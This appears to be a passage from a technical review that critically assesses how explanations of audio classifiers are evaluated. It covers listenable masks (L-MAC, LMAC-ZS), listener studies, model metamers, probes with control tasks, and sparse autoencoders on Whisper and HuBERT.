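where a, b and c are positive weights. The first term rewards masks whose kept part is enough to produce the answer. The second rewards masks that leave no evidence for it in the rest. The third penalises large masks. Paissan and colleagues use the classifier's own answer here, not the correct label, so that the mask also explains mistakes.

Paissan and colleagues write that the second term encourages smaller masks and so balances the first. Their formula implies that it encourages larger ones, because the surest way to leave no evidence behind is to keep everything. Suppose a and b are 1 and the classifier gives a recording a probability of 0.8 for "dog". A mask that isolates the bark might raise this to 0.9 and leave 0.05 for the rest, for a total of −2.89 before the size penalty. A mask that keeps the whole recording leaves only silence, which might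 get a probability of 0.02. The total is then −3.69, which is better because it is lower. Only the size penalty prevents the decoder from keeping everything, so the masks depend on how strong that penalty is.

After the first stage of training, researchers can fine-tune the decoder to make the explanations sound better, by adding a loss term that penalises the difference between the masked spectrogram and the original. If they added noise to the training recordings, they use the clean recording as the target. The term contains no information about the classifier, so it pulls the mask towards the complete, clean sound regardless of what the classifier relied on. To limit this effect, they apply the term only to recordings whose masks already resembled the target after the first stage.

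### Faithfulness scores and listeners' ratings

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a classifier of 50 kinds of everyday sound, using the average drop, increase and gain scores from deletion tests. On recordings with the kind of background noise used in training, the part kept by L-MAC raised the classifier's confidence for 36 percent of recordings, compared with 8.5 percent for Grad-CAM and below 2 percent for the other methods. This comparison favors L-MAC, because its training directly rewards a high p_kept, which the scores also measure. L-MAC also did better than random choice when Paissan and colleagues removed the top-ranked cells and retrained the classifier. But a method that marks connected regions can easily beat random cells in such a test, as Song and colleagues showed on images.

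Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. The average drop was 1.15 percent, yet the classifier kept its original answer for only 42 percent of recordings. When a masked recording gets a new answer, the old answer's probability can be at most one half, so a confident answer could not have changed without a large drop. Either the classifier was unsure about most of the recordings whose answers changed, or one of the scores is wrong.

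In the listening test, 15 people rated explanations from 0 to 100. They saw the classifier's predicted class and judged how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that class. They were also told to pay attention to audio quality. The comparison method was Listen-to-Interpret, which breaks a recording into recurring sound patterns and plays the relevant ones. Listeners heard four recordings from the Listen-to-Interpret website and five new mixtures of two sounds. The table shows their average ratings beside the faithfulness scores, which come from a much larger set of mixtures.

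| Method | Rating, website recordings | Rating, new mixtures | Same answer from the kept part | Average increase | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% | 60.6 | 4.8 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 70% | 37.6 | 10.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned on fewer recordings | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% | 45.9 | 8.1 |
| Listen-to-Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% | 5.0 | 25.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the ratings and lowered faithfulness on every measure in the table. Paissan and colleagues call the loss slight, but the average drop roughly doubled. The ratings rose by only a few points, and with 15 listeners and nine recordings the gains could be due to chance. The loss of faithfulness is better established. A developer who chose among the three versions of L-MAC by listeners' ratings alone would reject the most faithful one.

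The large difference between L-MAC and Listen-to-Interpret on the new mixtures is more convincing, and the ratings and faithfulness scores agree there. The results on the website recordings are harder to interpret. These recordings were chosen as examples of Listen-to-Interpret, which should favour that method. But its explanations presumably concerned that method's original classifier, whereas L-MAC explained the one that Paissan and colleagues had trained. If so, listeners compared explanations of two different models.

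The listeners judge how plausible an explanation is. If the classifier had recognised a dog by its owner's call, they would give a faithful explanation a low rating. They would give a high rating to the output of a program that separated out the bark without using the classifier. Including this output in the test would show how high a rating an explanation can get without any information about the classifier.

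### Masks that keep the whole recording

An explanation can sound clear and natural and still be worthless. The simplest example is the whole recording, played unchanged. A listener will hear the dog in it, with none of the gaps and distortions that masking introduces, but it does not distinguish what the classifier used from what it ignored.

Some faithfulness scores do not expose this either. For one of their comparisons, Paissan and colleagues mixed speech into the recordings and included a mask that keeps everything.

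| Score | L-MAC | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the kept part (higher is better) | 83% | 100% |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 2.73 | 0 |
| Fall in output when the marked part is removed (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 70.75 | 0 |
| Average gain (higher is better) | 39.64 | 0 |
| Average value of the mask | 0.05 | 1 |

A mask that keeps the whole recording gets the best result on the first three scores. It gets zero for average increase and average gain, because an unchanged recording cannot raise the classifier's confidence. But the average increase counts any rise, however small, so a mask that removed only a little noise might score highly by raising the confidence by a thousandth in most recordings. Its average gain would stay close to zero, so a tester needs to report the average gain together with the size of the mask.

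These figures also include the best evidence for L-MAC. Removing the part it marks reduced the classifier's output by 0.33, almost as much as removing the whole recording, although the mask's average value was only 0.05. Much of what the classifier relied on must have been in that small part. A mask of the same size over the loudest cells would be a useful comparison, since the target sounds had about twice the energy of the speech mixed into them.

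A listening test therefore needs to be run alongside a faithfulness test on the same explanations. It would also help to play listeners the unmasked recording as if it were one of the explanations. If they rate it as highly as the real explanations, their ratings reflect how clearly they can hear the expected sound.

### Explanations that depend on a text prompt

L-MAC works for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, extended it to classifiers whose classes the user describes in words. They applied the new method, LMAC-ZS, to a model called CLAP. One part of CLAP turns a recording into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. Training makes the two lists similar when the sentence describes the recording. To classify a sound, the user writes a prompt for each class, such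 as "this is the sound of cat", and CLAP selects the prompt whose list is most similar to the recording's. Such a classifier is called "zero-shot" because it needs no training examples labelled with the chosen classes.

The decoder of LMAC-ZS takes both the recording and a prompt, so it can produce a different mask for every prompt. Let Cᵢⱼ be the similarity between prompt i and recording j, and C′ᵢⱼ the similarity after masking. Training minimises

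Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ| + size penalty + diversity penalty

The first term is smallest when masking leaves the similarities unchanged. The diversity penalty compares the masks that two prompts produce for the same recording. The more the prompts differ, the more the two masked recordings should differ. A mask that kept everything would reduce the first term to zero, but it would incur a diversity penalty because it would leave the same sound for every prompt.

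Paissan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with recordings of cats. LMAC-ZS marked the relevant parts when given a prompt for "cat" and almost nothing when given one for "glass breaking", while Grad-CAM++ produced the same map for both. This is a real advantage, since a map that is the same for both prompts cannot be specific to either. However, the training rewards empty masks for unrelated prompts, because silence often matches the recording's low similarity to the prompt and an empty mask incurs no size penalty. The empty masks therefore show that the decoder has learned which prompts fit a recording, but not that its masks for fitting prompts mark the right sounds.

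Paissan and colleagues call the empty mask correct because there is nothing to explain. But a user may well want to know why a similarity score is low. For example, CLAP may give "glass breaking" a low score because it detects a meow, and an explanation of that score should mark the meow.

The faithfulness scores are mixed. On the set of 50 everyday sounds, the listenable version of LMAC-ZS had an average drop of 4.3 percent, compared with 9.0 for Grad-CAM++, even though the LMAC-ZS masks were less than a third as large. With speech mixed in, Grad-CAM++ did better (12.2 against 15.9), but its masks had an average value of 0.34, compared with 0.05 for LMAC-ZS. Another score, the fall in probability when the marked part is removed, seems useless here. It was 0.78 or 0.79 for every method, even SmoothGrad, whose masks had an average value of 0.0001, so removing what they marked should hardly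 have affected the classifier.

Making the explanations listenable also lowered CLAP's accuracy in this case, from 80.7 to 78.9 percent. For the listenable version, Paissan and colleagues used recordings sampled at 16 kHz instead of 44.1 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz.

Prompts would allow a stricter listening test than ratings do. A tester could take a mixture of a dog and rain, play the explanation for either the "dog" or the "rain" prompt, and ask the listener which prompt produced it. A mask that kept the whole recording would sound the same for both, so listeners could only guess. Consistently correct answers would show that the explanation distinguishes between the two prompts, but not that CLAP relied on the marked sound.

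### Preference, prediction and finding errors

Ratings such as those for L-MAC show which explanation people prefer. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and heart tracings to find out which they preferred. Preference matters to a company that wants customers to read its explanations, but people can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) object that studies with people often ask subjective questions about usefulness without measuring it. They test whether saliency maps for images improve the decisions of people who develop models. Along with SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, they include an "oracle" explanation, which is useful as a control. If even a correct explanation does not help people, the problem is in the task or the presentation, and a more faithful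 method would not solve it.

In a stricter test, people predict the model's output from the explanation. With sound, they can easily do well just by recognising what they hear. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 of 100 recordings, and listeners always recognise the real sound. If they hear the whole recording and name the sound, they will predict those 80 outputs correctly without knowing anything about the classifier, but they will mispredict the 20 outputs where the classifier was wrong. A good explanation of an error would let them hear what caused it, such as a squeaking door that was classified as a cat. The tester should therefore report prediction accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs, and compare both figures with the accuracy of predictions made from the original recording.

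This problem affects any comparison of audible and visual explanations. *AudioMNIST* (2018), the paper on spoken digits that Becker and colleagues revised for a journal in 2024, introduces audible heatmaps, which present attribution as sound. In its user study, people could interpret the audible explanations better than the visual ones. This is unsurprising, since most people can recognise a spoken digit but can't read a spectrogram. The result supports using sound to communicate an explanation, but such an advantage can arise even if the explanation is unfaithful. A person who recognised the digit in the playback would usually match the network's answer without learning what the network used.

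The advantage of sound also depends on which picture it is compared with. *AudioViewer* (2020) describes a method that turns speech into images, such as faces or handwritten digits, so that people can tell sounds apart by sight. When people matched or grouped sounds from pictures alone, they were right 66 percent of the time with mel spectrograms and 86 percent with the best learned images, which were faces. For whole words, the figures were 60 and 86 percent. The study did not involve explanations of a model, but it shows that a mel spectrogram is a poor way to show speech to untrained people, so sound may have a smaller advantage over a better picture.

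Finding errors is the most practical of these tasks, because a developer or user has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Listening to the original recording is often enough to detect an error, such as a classifier labeling a crying baby "cat". An explanation can help more when the recording is long or contains many sounds, or when the answer is right for the wrong reason, as with the coughs in happy speech. For speaker recognition or medical audio, listeners may not know the right answer even after hearing the whole recording.

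### Digits in an unfamiliar script

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, studied what happens when people can see an explanation clearly but don't know what the data mean. They asked 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits, some in the familiar Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before judging each script's digits, participants saw a labeled standard form of each one. The explanations showed the three training images nearest to the one being classified, according to a method that takes the network's feature weights into account.

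Each participant saw 21 items in each script, 12 that the network had classified correctly and nine that it had classified incorrectly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the classification was correct and how helpful the explanation was. To calculate how often people recognised correct and incorrect answers, Ford and Keane counted a correctness rating of 4 or 5 as "correct" and one of 1 or 2 as "error".

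| Measure | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers recognised as correct | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations, correct answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations, errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per item, correct answers | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds per item, errors | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The participants had far more trouble with errors in the unfamiliar script. They may not have known how much a handwritten digit can vary before it becomes a different one. An English reader knows that a "2" can have a loop at the bottom, but doesn't know what variations are possible in the Kannada "3". The printed form shows one good example of each digit, but not how much handwritten versions can differ from it.

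Participants missed most of the Kannada errors, but they rated the explanations for them 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly higher than those for familiar errors. They also reported about the same trust in the system for both scripts. Ratings of helpfulness and trust alone would not have shown how badly participants were doing. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful when they find the judgement easy. This fits the high ratings for correct answers in both scripts, but not the higher rating for Kannada errors than for familiar ones.

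Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations did not improve people's ability to find errors in Kannada, but their experiment cannot show this because every participant saw an explanation for every item. An earlier study by Kenny and others, which Ford and Keane describe, included people who saw no explanations, but it tested only familiar digits. People who saw explanations still recognised the network's errors, but judged them less incorrect than people who saw none. The nearest training examples can make an error look reasonable by showing that similar shapes do have the label the network wrongly chose.

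People who listen to explanations of speaker recognition may be in a similar position to the participants who judged Kannada digits. They don't know how much one person's vowels vary or how different two people's vowels usually are. One reference recording of the speaker would have the same limitation as the printed digit. Several recordings of that speaker and of similar voices would give listeners some idea of both. The Kannada experiment suggests that a tester should include many of the model's errors, since people recognised 90 percent of correct answers even in a script they could not read.

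### Turning other data into sound

Sound could also be used to explain models that do not process audio. In *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) propose "sonified" explanations for images, medical signals and other data. They argue that saliency maps are not intuitive for data such as bank transactions or signals from several medical sensors. A driver or surgeon who has to look elsewhere could listen to an explanation, as could someone with impaired sight. For audio models, they suggest separating a recording into its sources and playing the ones that mattered to the model's answer, or playing similar examples from the training data. They also suggest playing a slightly altered recording for which the model would have given a different answer.

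Schuller and colleagues present a research programme and did not test sonified explanations on people. They describe evaluating such explanations as a novel problem, with no benchmark for comparing sound with pictures. They somewhat exaggerate the field's novelty by writing that no explanation methods tailored to audio existed, since Haunschmid and colleagues had published audioLIME a year earlier. They also claim that people take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye, but offer no experimental support.

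When an audio model's explanation is played as sound, listeners can use what they already know about barks, words and voices. A bank transaction has no natural sound, so a designer must choose one, for instance by using a higher pitch for a larger amount, and listeners must learn this code before they can understand the explanation. People can learn simple codes of this kind, as they do with hospital monitors that lower the pitch of their beep as a patient's blood oxygen falls. But those monitors convey a single quantity, while an explanation of a heart tracing would have to convey both the shape of the wave and the importance of each part. Listeners also could not glance back at an earlier moment as they could with a picture.

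Turning such data into sound also does not tell the listener what the data mean. A cardiologist who cannot judge whether a highlighted wave should matter will not judge it any better by hearing it as a tone. A test of sonified explanations could adapt Ford and Keane's design. Cardiologists and laypeople would judge the same classifications with audio explanations, with visual explanations, and with no explanation, and the tester would count how many of the network's errors each group found.

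## Testing claims about neurons and features inside the model

Researchers make general claims about the inside of a network, for instance that one neuron in a speech recogniser detects the sound "s". Such a claim is easier to refute than a saliency map, which explains a single classification, because it can be tested on any recording. The neuron should be active during "s" and quiet during other sounds, and switching it off should make the recogniser worse at "s".

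### Synthesising an input that activates a neuron

In feature visualisation, a researcher synthesises an input x that strongly activates a chosen neuron. She starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation a(x) changes with each input value, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Usually she maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural inputs, such as pictures with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength.

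Images synthesised to activate a neuron often contain curves, fur or eyes, which a viewer can name even when they are distorted or repeated across the picture. Synthesised spectrograms have similar distortions, but most people could not name the sound even from a perfect spectrogram. Playing the spectrogram as audio may not help, because the synthesis can combine frequencies in ways that no voice or object does. A phonetician can still look for known patterns such as formants, if the neuron responds to something that simple.

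Krug and Stober synthesised inputs for neurons in an 11-layer convolutional recogniser that turns spectrograms into letters. For the vowel in "at", written /AE/, they took the five second-layer neurons that responded most and synthesised one spectrogram for all five. It had high energy near 700 and 1,900 hertz, where they expected the vowel's formants. The spectrogram for "t" showed several quick changes from high to low energy at most frequencies. A real "t" has only one such change, but the pattern can repeat in a synthesised input because the input isn't tied to a single moment.

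The spectrograms synthesised for deeper layers contained repetitive patterns that differed between phonemes but looked unnatural. Krug and Stober left these spectrograms out of the paper because they are hard to interpret. They considered a stronger penalty but rightly warned that it could mislead, because a strong enough penalty will make any result look like speech. In an earlier paper, *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019), they trained a recogniser so that similar neurons lay next to each other on a grid. Inputs synthesised for the region that responded most to a phoneme showed no pattern typical of that phoneme, probably because the response was spread over many regions.

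### Averaging the responses to a phoneme

To find the neurons that respond to /AE/, Krug and Stober adapted a technique from brain research. Neuroscientists average many EEG recordings aligned at the same stimulus, so that unrelated activity cancels out. Krug and Stober did the same with a layer's activations for many examples of one phoneme. They aligned the examples at the moment when activation multiplied by the size of the gradient was greatest, averaged them, and subtracted the average over all recordings. They then multiplied the result by the average gradient m, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

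profile = m × (average for the phoneme − average for all recordings)

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.9 for /AE/ and 0.4 overall. If m is 0.2, the profile value is only 0.1, because the output is not very sensitive to this neuron.

The input-layer profiles are the averaged spectrograms that resembled those in a phonetics textbook. They are weak evidence about the network, because an average of many well-aligned recordings of a vowel will show its formants whatever the network does with them. The synthesised spectrogram is better evidence because it started from noise. But Krug and Stober chose the five neurons for their response to /AE/, and some neurons in an untrained network may also respond to those frequencies by chance. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the match is due to training.

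They then clustered the profiles in each layer to see whether similar phonemes had similar profiles. To judge the clusters they used the silhouette score. For one phoneme, let d₁ be the average distance to the others in its cluster and d₂ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(d₂ − d₁)/max(d₁, d₂)

If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 5, it is 0.6. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart.

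In the deeper layers, the clusters were more distinct for phonemes than for letters, although the network outputs letters. The silhouette score fell from the input to the fifth layer and peaked in the ninth, where the clusters were large and did not separate the kinds of phoneme that phoneticians distinguish. Those kinds appeared only from the tenth layer on, where the score was lower, so a researcher who looked only at the score would have picked the wrong layer. Krug and Stober suspect the score dropped because the last two layers have many more neurons, which changes the distances.

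Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers in Unsupervised Acoustic Word Classification*, averaged all the channels of a layer into one curve over time that they could test statistically. They compared the "s" in 60 recordings of "ask" with the "sh" in 60 recordings of "wash". The curves for the two sounds differed in shape in the first layer, but only in height in the fourth. The layers respond differently in the two cases, but the sounds also differ in their neighbours and in their position in the word, and either could have contributed. Comparing "sip" with "ship" would avoid most of this problem.

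### Sounds that a network cannot tell apart

Even a synthesised sound that nobody recognises can be informative if a researcher knows what it has in common with a real one. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesised sounds and images to match a network's internal response to a natural one. For a recording x and a stage of the network with activations A, they started from white noise x′ and changed it to minimise

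‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

The result is a model metamer. If the match is exact, every later stage must produce the same output for both sounds, because later stages receive only these activations. In the 2023 study, the researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original sound and its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired natural sounds match each other.

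Twenty listeners heard two-second metamers of speech made from two word-recognition networks, and chose the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options. They recognised far fewer words when the metamers came from late stages of the networks, and many of these metamers sounded like noise. The networks still classified them as the original words.

A metamer that people can't recognise shows that the network has discarded differences that matter to human listeners. This refutes the claim that the tested stage represents a word the way people hear it, but it does not show which part of the original recording the network used. The network may also behave more like a listener on natural speech than on sounds that started as noise. Feather and colleagues point out that passing the test proves little, since a network that merely copied its input would pass.

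The unrecognisable metamers suggest that Krug and Stober's method may have worked, producing unnatural spectrograms because the deeper layers respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Feather and colleagues avoided penalising unnatural inputs because doing so would hide such differences between networks and people. When they added a smoothness penalty for an image network, people recognised more of the metamers, though the network had not changed.

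Feather and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained networks on inputs altered to mislead them. The metamers became easier to recognise, though many from late stages remained unrecognisable. For sound, altering a spectrogram-like picture modelled on the ear worked better than altering the waveform.

Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this for images, where metamers matched to several networks could look natural even when they came from late layers. Other networks might therefore replace human judges for data such as DNA, which people cannot judge, although they would show only whether a network is unusual, not whether it is right.

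### Probes and untrained networks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the current phoneme, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. But the recording already contained that information, and even a network with random weights can preserve much of it in its activations.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed three speech networks before and after training. For the network that learned to match spoken captions with pictures, they could predict the phoneme at a single moment only slightly better from the trained network's activations than from the untrained network's. The difference was clearer when they pooled the activations over the whole utterance and predicted which phonemes occurred in it. They point out that several earlier studies had reported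 phonemes in speech networks without testing an untrained one. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) includes this comparison, probing four trained models and an untrained one for phonemes and tones in five languages.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on a text network. Their probes chose each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 labels. "Dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

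| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned almost any labels it was given, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how the network represents grammar. The choice of layer can also depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the network's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

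A probe can have low selectivity even if it learns little by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 percent on a control task, although other evidence suggested that it had learned little. The activations identify each word, so they already contain most of what a probe needs to look up a random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label.

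For speech, a control that targets something the probe might use by mistake is better than one that gives each phoneme a random label, since a probe could recognise the phoneme and learn that label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, controls for a step's position in a chain of reasoning, because early steps succeeded more often than late ones. One control gives all steps at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position, and the real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases. A tester who probes a speech network for anger could use the same controls for speaker identity, in case some speakers sound angry in most of their recordings.

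*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) uses probes with 256 hidden units and repeats the phoneme task with a linear probe to check that the results do not come from the hidden layer. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not fully replace a control task, because even Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71 percent of the random labels.

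None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. A recogniser's activations may reveal whether the speaker is a man or a woman even if that information has no effect on the transcript.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It turns the activations h into a longer list of features z, of which only a few are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

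z = σ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b so that ĥ is close to h. The function σ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the largest.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech. They used 6,144 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons, with about 50 active at each moment. Other researchers have applied the method to models that compress sound (*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) and to detecting Parkinson's disease from speech (*From Black Box to Biomarker*, 2025). One good reason for doing so, given in the Parkinson's study, is that breathy or quiet speech runs through a whole recording, so a map over time cannot locate it, but a feature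 could represent it.

Researchers test whether features mean anything by comparing them with labels, using descriptions of them to predict their activity, or changing them and observing the effect. Reconstructing the activations accurately does not show that the features are meaningful.

### Comparing features with labels

Suppose a feature is active in 200 frames, or short slices of a recording, and annotators marked /s/ in 150 of them. The recordings contain 300 frames of /s/ in total. Then

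precision = 150/200 = 0.75

recall = 150/300 = 0.5

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

The F1 score alone doesn't show what kind of mismatch there is. A feature active in 700 frames, including all 300 of /s/, would have a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1 and the same F1 of 0.6. It might respond to hissing sounds in general, while the feature in the first example might respond to /s/ only before certain vowels. Some of the mismatch could also come from inaccurate phoneme boundaries.

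Aparin and colleagues found a HuBERT feature that matched the label "whisper" with an F1 of 0.6. They also found features for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. A tester who picks the best of 6,144 features will find some matches by luck, so she should calculate the final score on recordings she did not use to choose the feature.

For phonemes, they labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They then counted a new frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92 percent for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT. This rule is lenient because many features can be active at once. If 20 active features had labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, at least one would be right 41 percent of the time, rising to 73 percent with 50 features. Shuffling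 the labels among the features would give the true chance level. Training an autoencoder on a network with random weights would be a further check, given what Chrupała and colleagues found with probes.

### Predicting activity from a description

A written description of a feature can cover anything, including properties that annotators did not think to label. A tester can check the description by giving it to a person or a model that has not seen the feature's activity. The person or model predicts in which new recordings, or at which moments, the feature will be active, and the tester compares these predictions with the real activity.

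Aparin and colleagues produced such descriptions automatically. They joined the frames in which a feature was most active into two-second clips, then used one model to caption the clips and a language model to summarise the captions. This gave descriptions such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but for a feature that responded to the syllable "ba", it gave "a man is speaking". Joined fragments of speech may not sound like real speech, and the captioning model was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds.

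The paper's main text does not score these descriptions on new recordings. Such a test would expose descriptions that are too broad. Suppose men speak in 1,000 frames, and the sound that triggers the activity, "ba", occurs in 20 of them. The description "a man is speaking" predicts activity in all 1,000 frames, so its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.02. Without the test, the description looks reasonable because a man is speaking in every example.

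Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) think audio models cannot yet describe features reliably. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, they instead use linear probes to connect the features of music and audio models with measured pitch, loudness and brightness of tone. The probes predicted the right pitch out of 66 options for 75 to 87 percent of the test data. Their accuracy was 17 to 63 percent for loudness and 17 to 46 percent for brightness, with 20 options for each. A program can check these predictions, but they cannot express sounds such as "ba" or "laughter".

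### Switching features off and turning them up

A feature can match its label and description perfectly without affecting the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, stresses that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. A tester can set the feature to zero or raise it, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network on them.

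Aparin and colleagues removed features one by one, starting with those that best distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels. After they had removed 1,152 features, or 19 percent, "A" was almost unrecognisable from the activations, while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27 percent were gone. The features are therefore somewhat specific, but no small group of them represents "A". Erasing information about traits such as accent required removing about 2,000 features. Identifying a trait often took far fewer, about 10 to 150 for tasks with two classes, so the remaining features must carry much of the same information. As with redundant cues in a recording, switching off one feature may have no effect even if that feature matters.

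For their classification tasks, they trained a new classifier on the altered activations. Like retraining after a deletion test, this measures what information remains in the activations, not how Whisper or HuBERT would have used it.

They tested whether they could stop Whisper from detecting speech in recordings that contain none. They found the 100 features that best predicted this mistake and shifted each in the opposite direction. The table compares this with shifting the activations along a single direction without an autoencoder. False detections are recordings without speech in which Whisper detected speech, given as a share of each of three test sets.

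| Change to the activations | False detections, Musan | False detections, FSD50K | False detections, WHAM | Word errors on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.2% |
| Single direction | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| Features, weak shift | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Features, strong shift | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

The weak shift removed about 70 percent of the false detections with few side effects. The strong shift removed nearly all of them but also ruined the transcripts, so tests like this need to measure side effects too. This shows that the 100 features together influence whether Whisper detects speech. It is weak evidence of what any one of them represents, and the researchers had selected them to predict the same quantity that the test measures. The single direction also worked to some extent, although it may not have been comparable in strength.

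When a model generates sound, a tester can change its features and measure the effect in the output. Paek and colleagues added a probe's weights for a chosen pitch to the features and turned the result back into sound. In the example they show, the pitch moved towards the target while loudness and brightness stayed largely the same. This tests a combination of features, since the weights change many at once.

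*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that changing emotion features raised the average pitch by 23 hertz. When the changes were strong, speech remained more intelligible than when the researchers shifted all the activations along one direction. Higher pitch alone does not confirm that a feature represents a particular emotion, because pitch rises with both fear and anger. Listeners who did not know the target could name the emotion they heard.

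### Features that match no label

Many features will match nothing in the annotations, sometimes because the annotations are incomplete. The datasets that Aparin and colleagues used had no label for "ringing alarms", for example, though anyone can recognise the sound. They also averaged the spectrograms around the moments when a feature was active, and found one HuBERT feature that marks the beginning of speech and another that marks its end. These claims are easy to test on new recordings, even though no annotator had marked these moments.

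Some features may be by-products of the autoencoder. Testers can check for this by retraining it from a different random start and seeing which features return. Aparin and colleagues write that more than half do, but their counts for HuBERT range from 7 percent in the first layer to 70 percent in the tenth. A feature that doesn't return is a weak candidate for a discovery. Even a feature that returns may have no effect on the output, so the tester also needs to switch it off and see whether the output changes.

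Aparin and colleagues found features whose activity correlated with the EEG of people listening to audiobooks. Many responded to particular vowels, but not to every instance of them. These features could be responding to a distinction that phoneticians have no name for. But the brain also responds to changes in loudness, so a feature that only followed the loudness of vowels could produce the same correlation. Comparing instances of the same vowel at equal loudness would help separate the two explanations.

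Unmatched features matter more in biology and medicine, where researchers hope they will reveal something new. Aparin and colleagues cite studies by Simon and Zou and by Gujral and others, who found that features of protein models align with biological annotations. Those annotations are incomplete, so an unmatched feature might mark a part of the protein whose function nobody has described. To test whether the feature marks something real in the protein, a biologist could alter that part and measure whether the protein still works. Switching the feature off would show whether the model uses it.

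A feature that is more active for Parkinson's patients than for healthy speakers might reveal an unknown symptom, or it might respond to the microphone used to record the patients. Describing the feature and switching it on or off cannot settle this, because a model that relies on the microphone would pass both tests. Researchers would need recordings of patients and healthy speakers made with the same equipment, preferably at several clinics.
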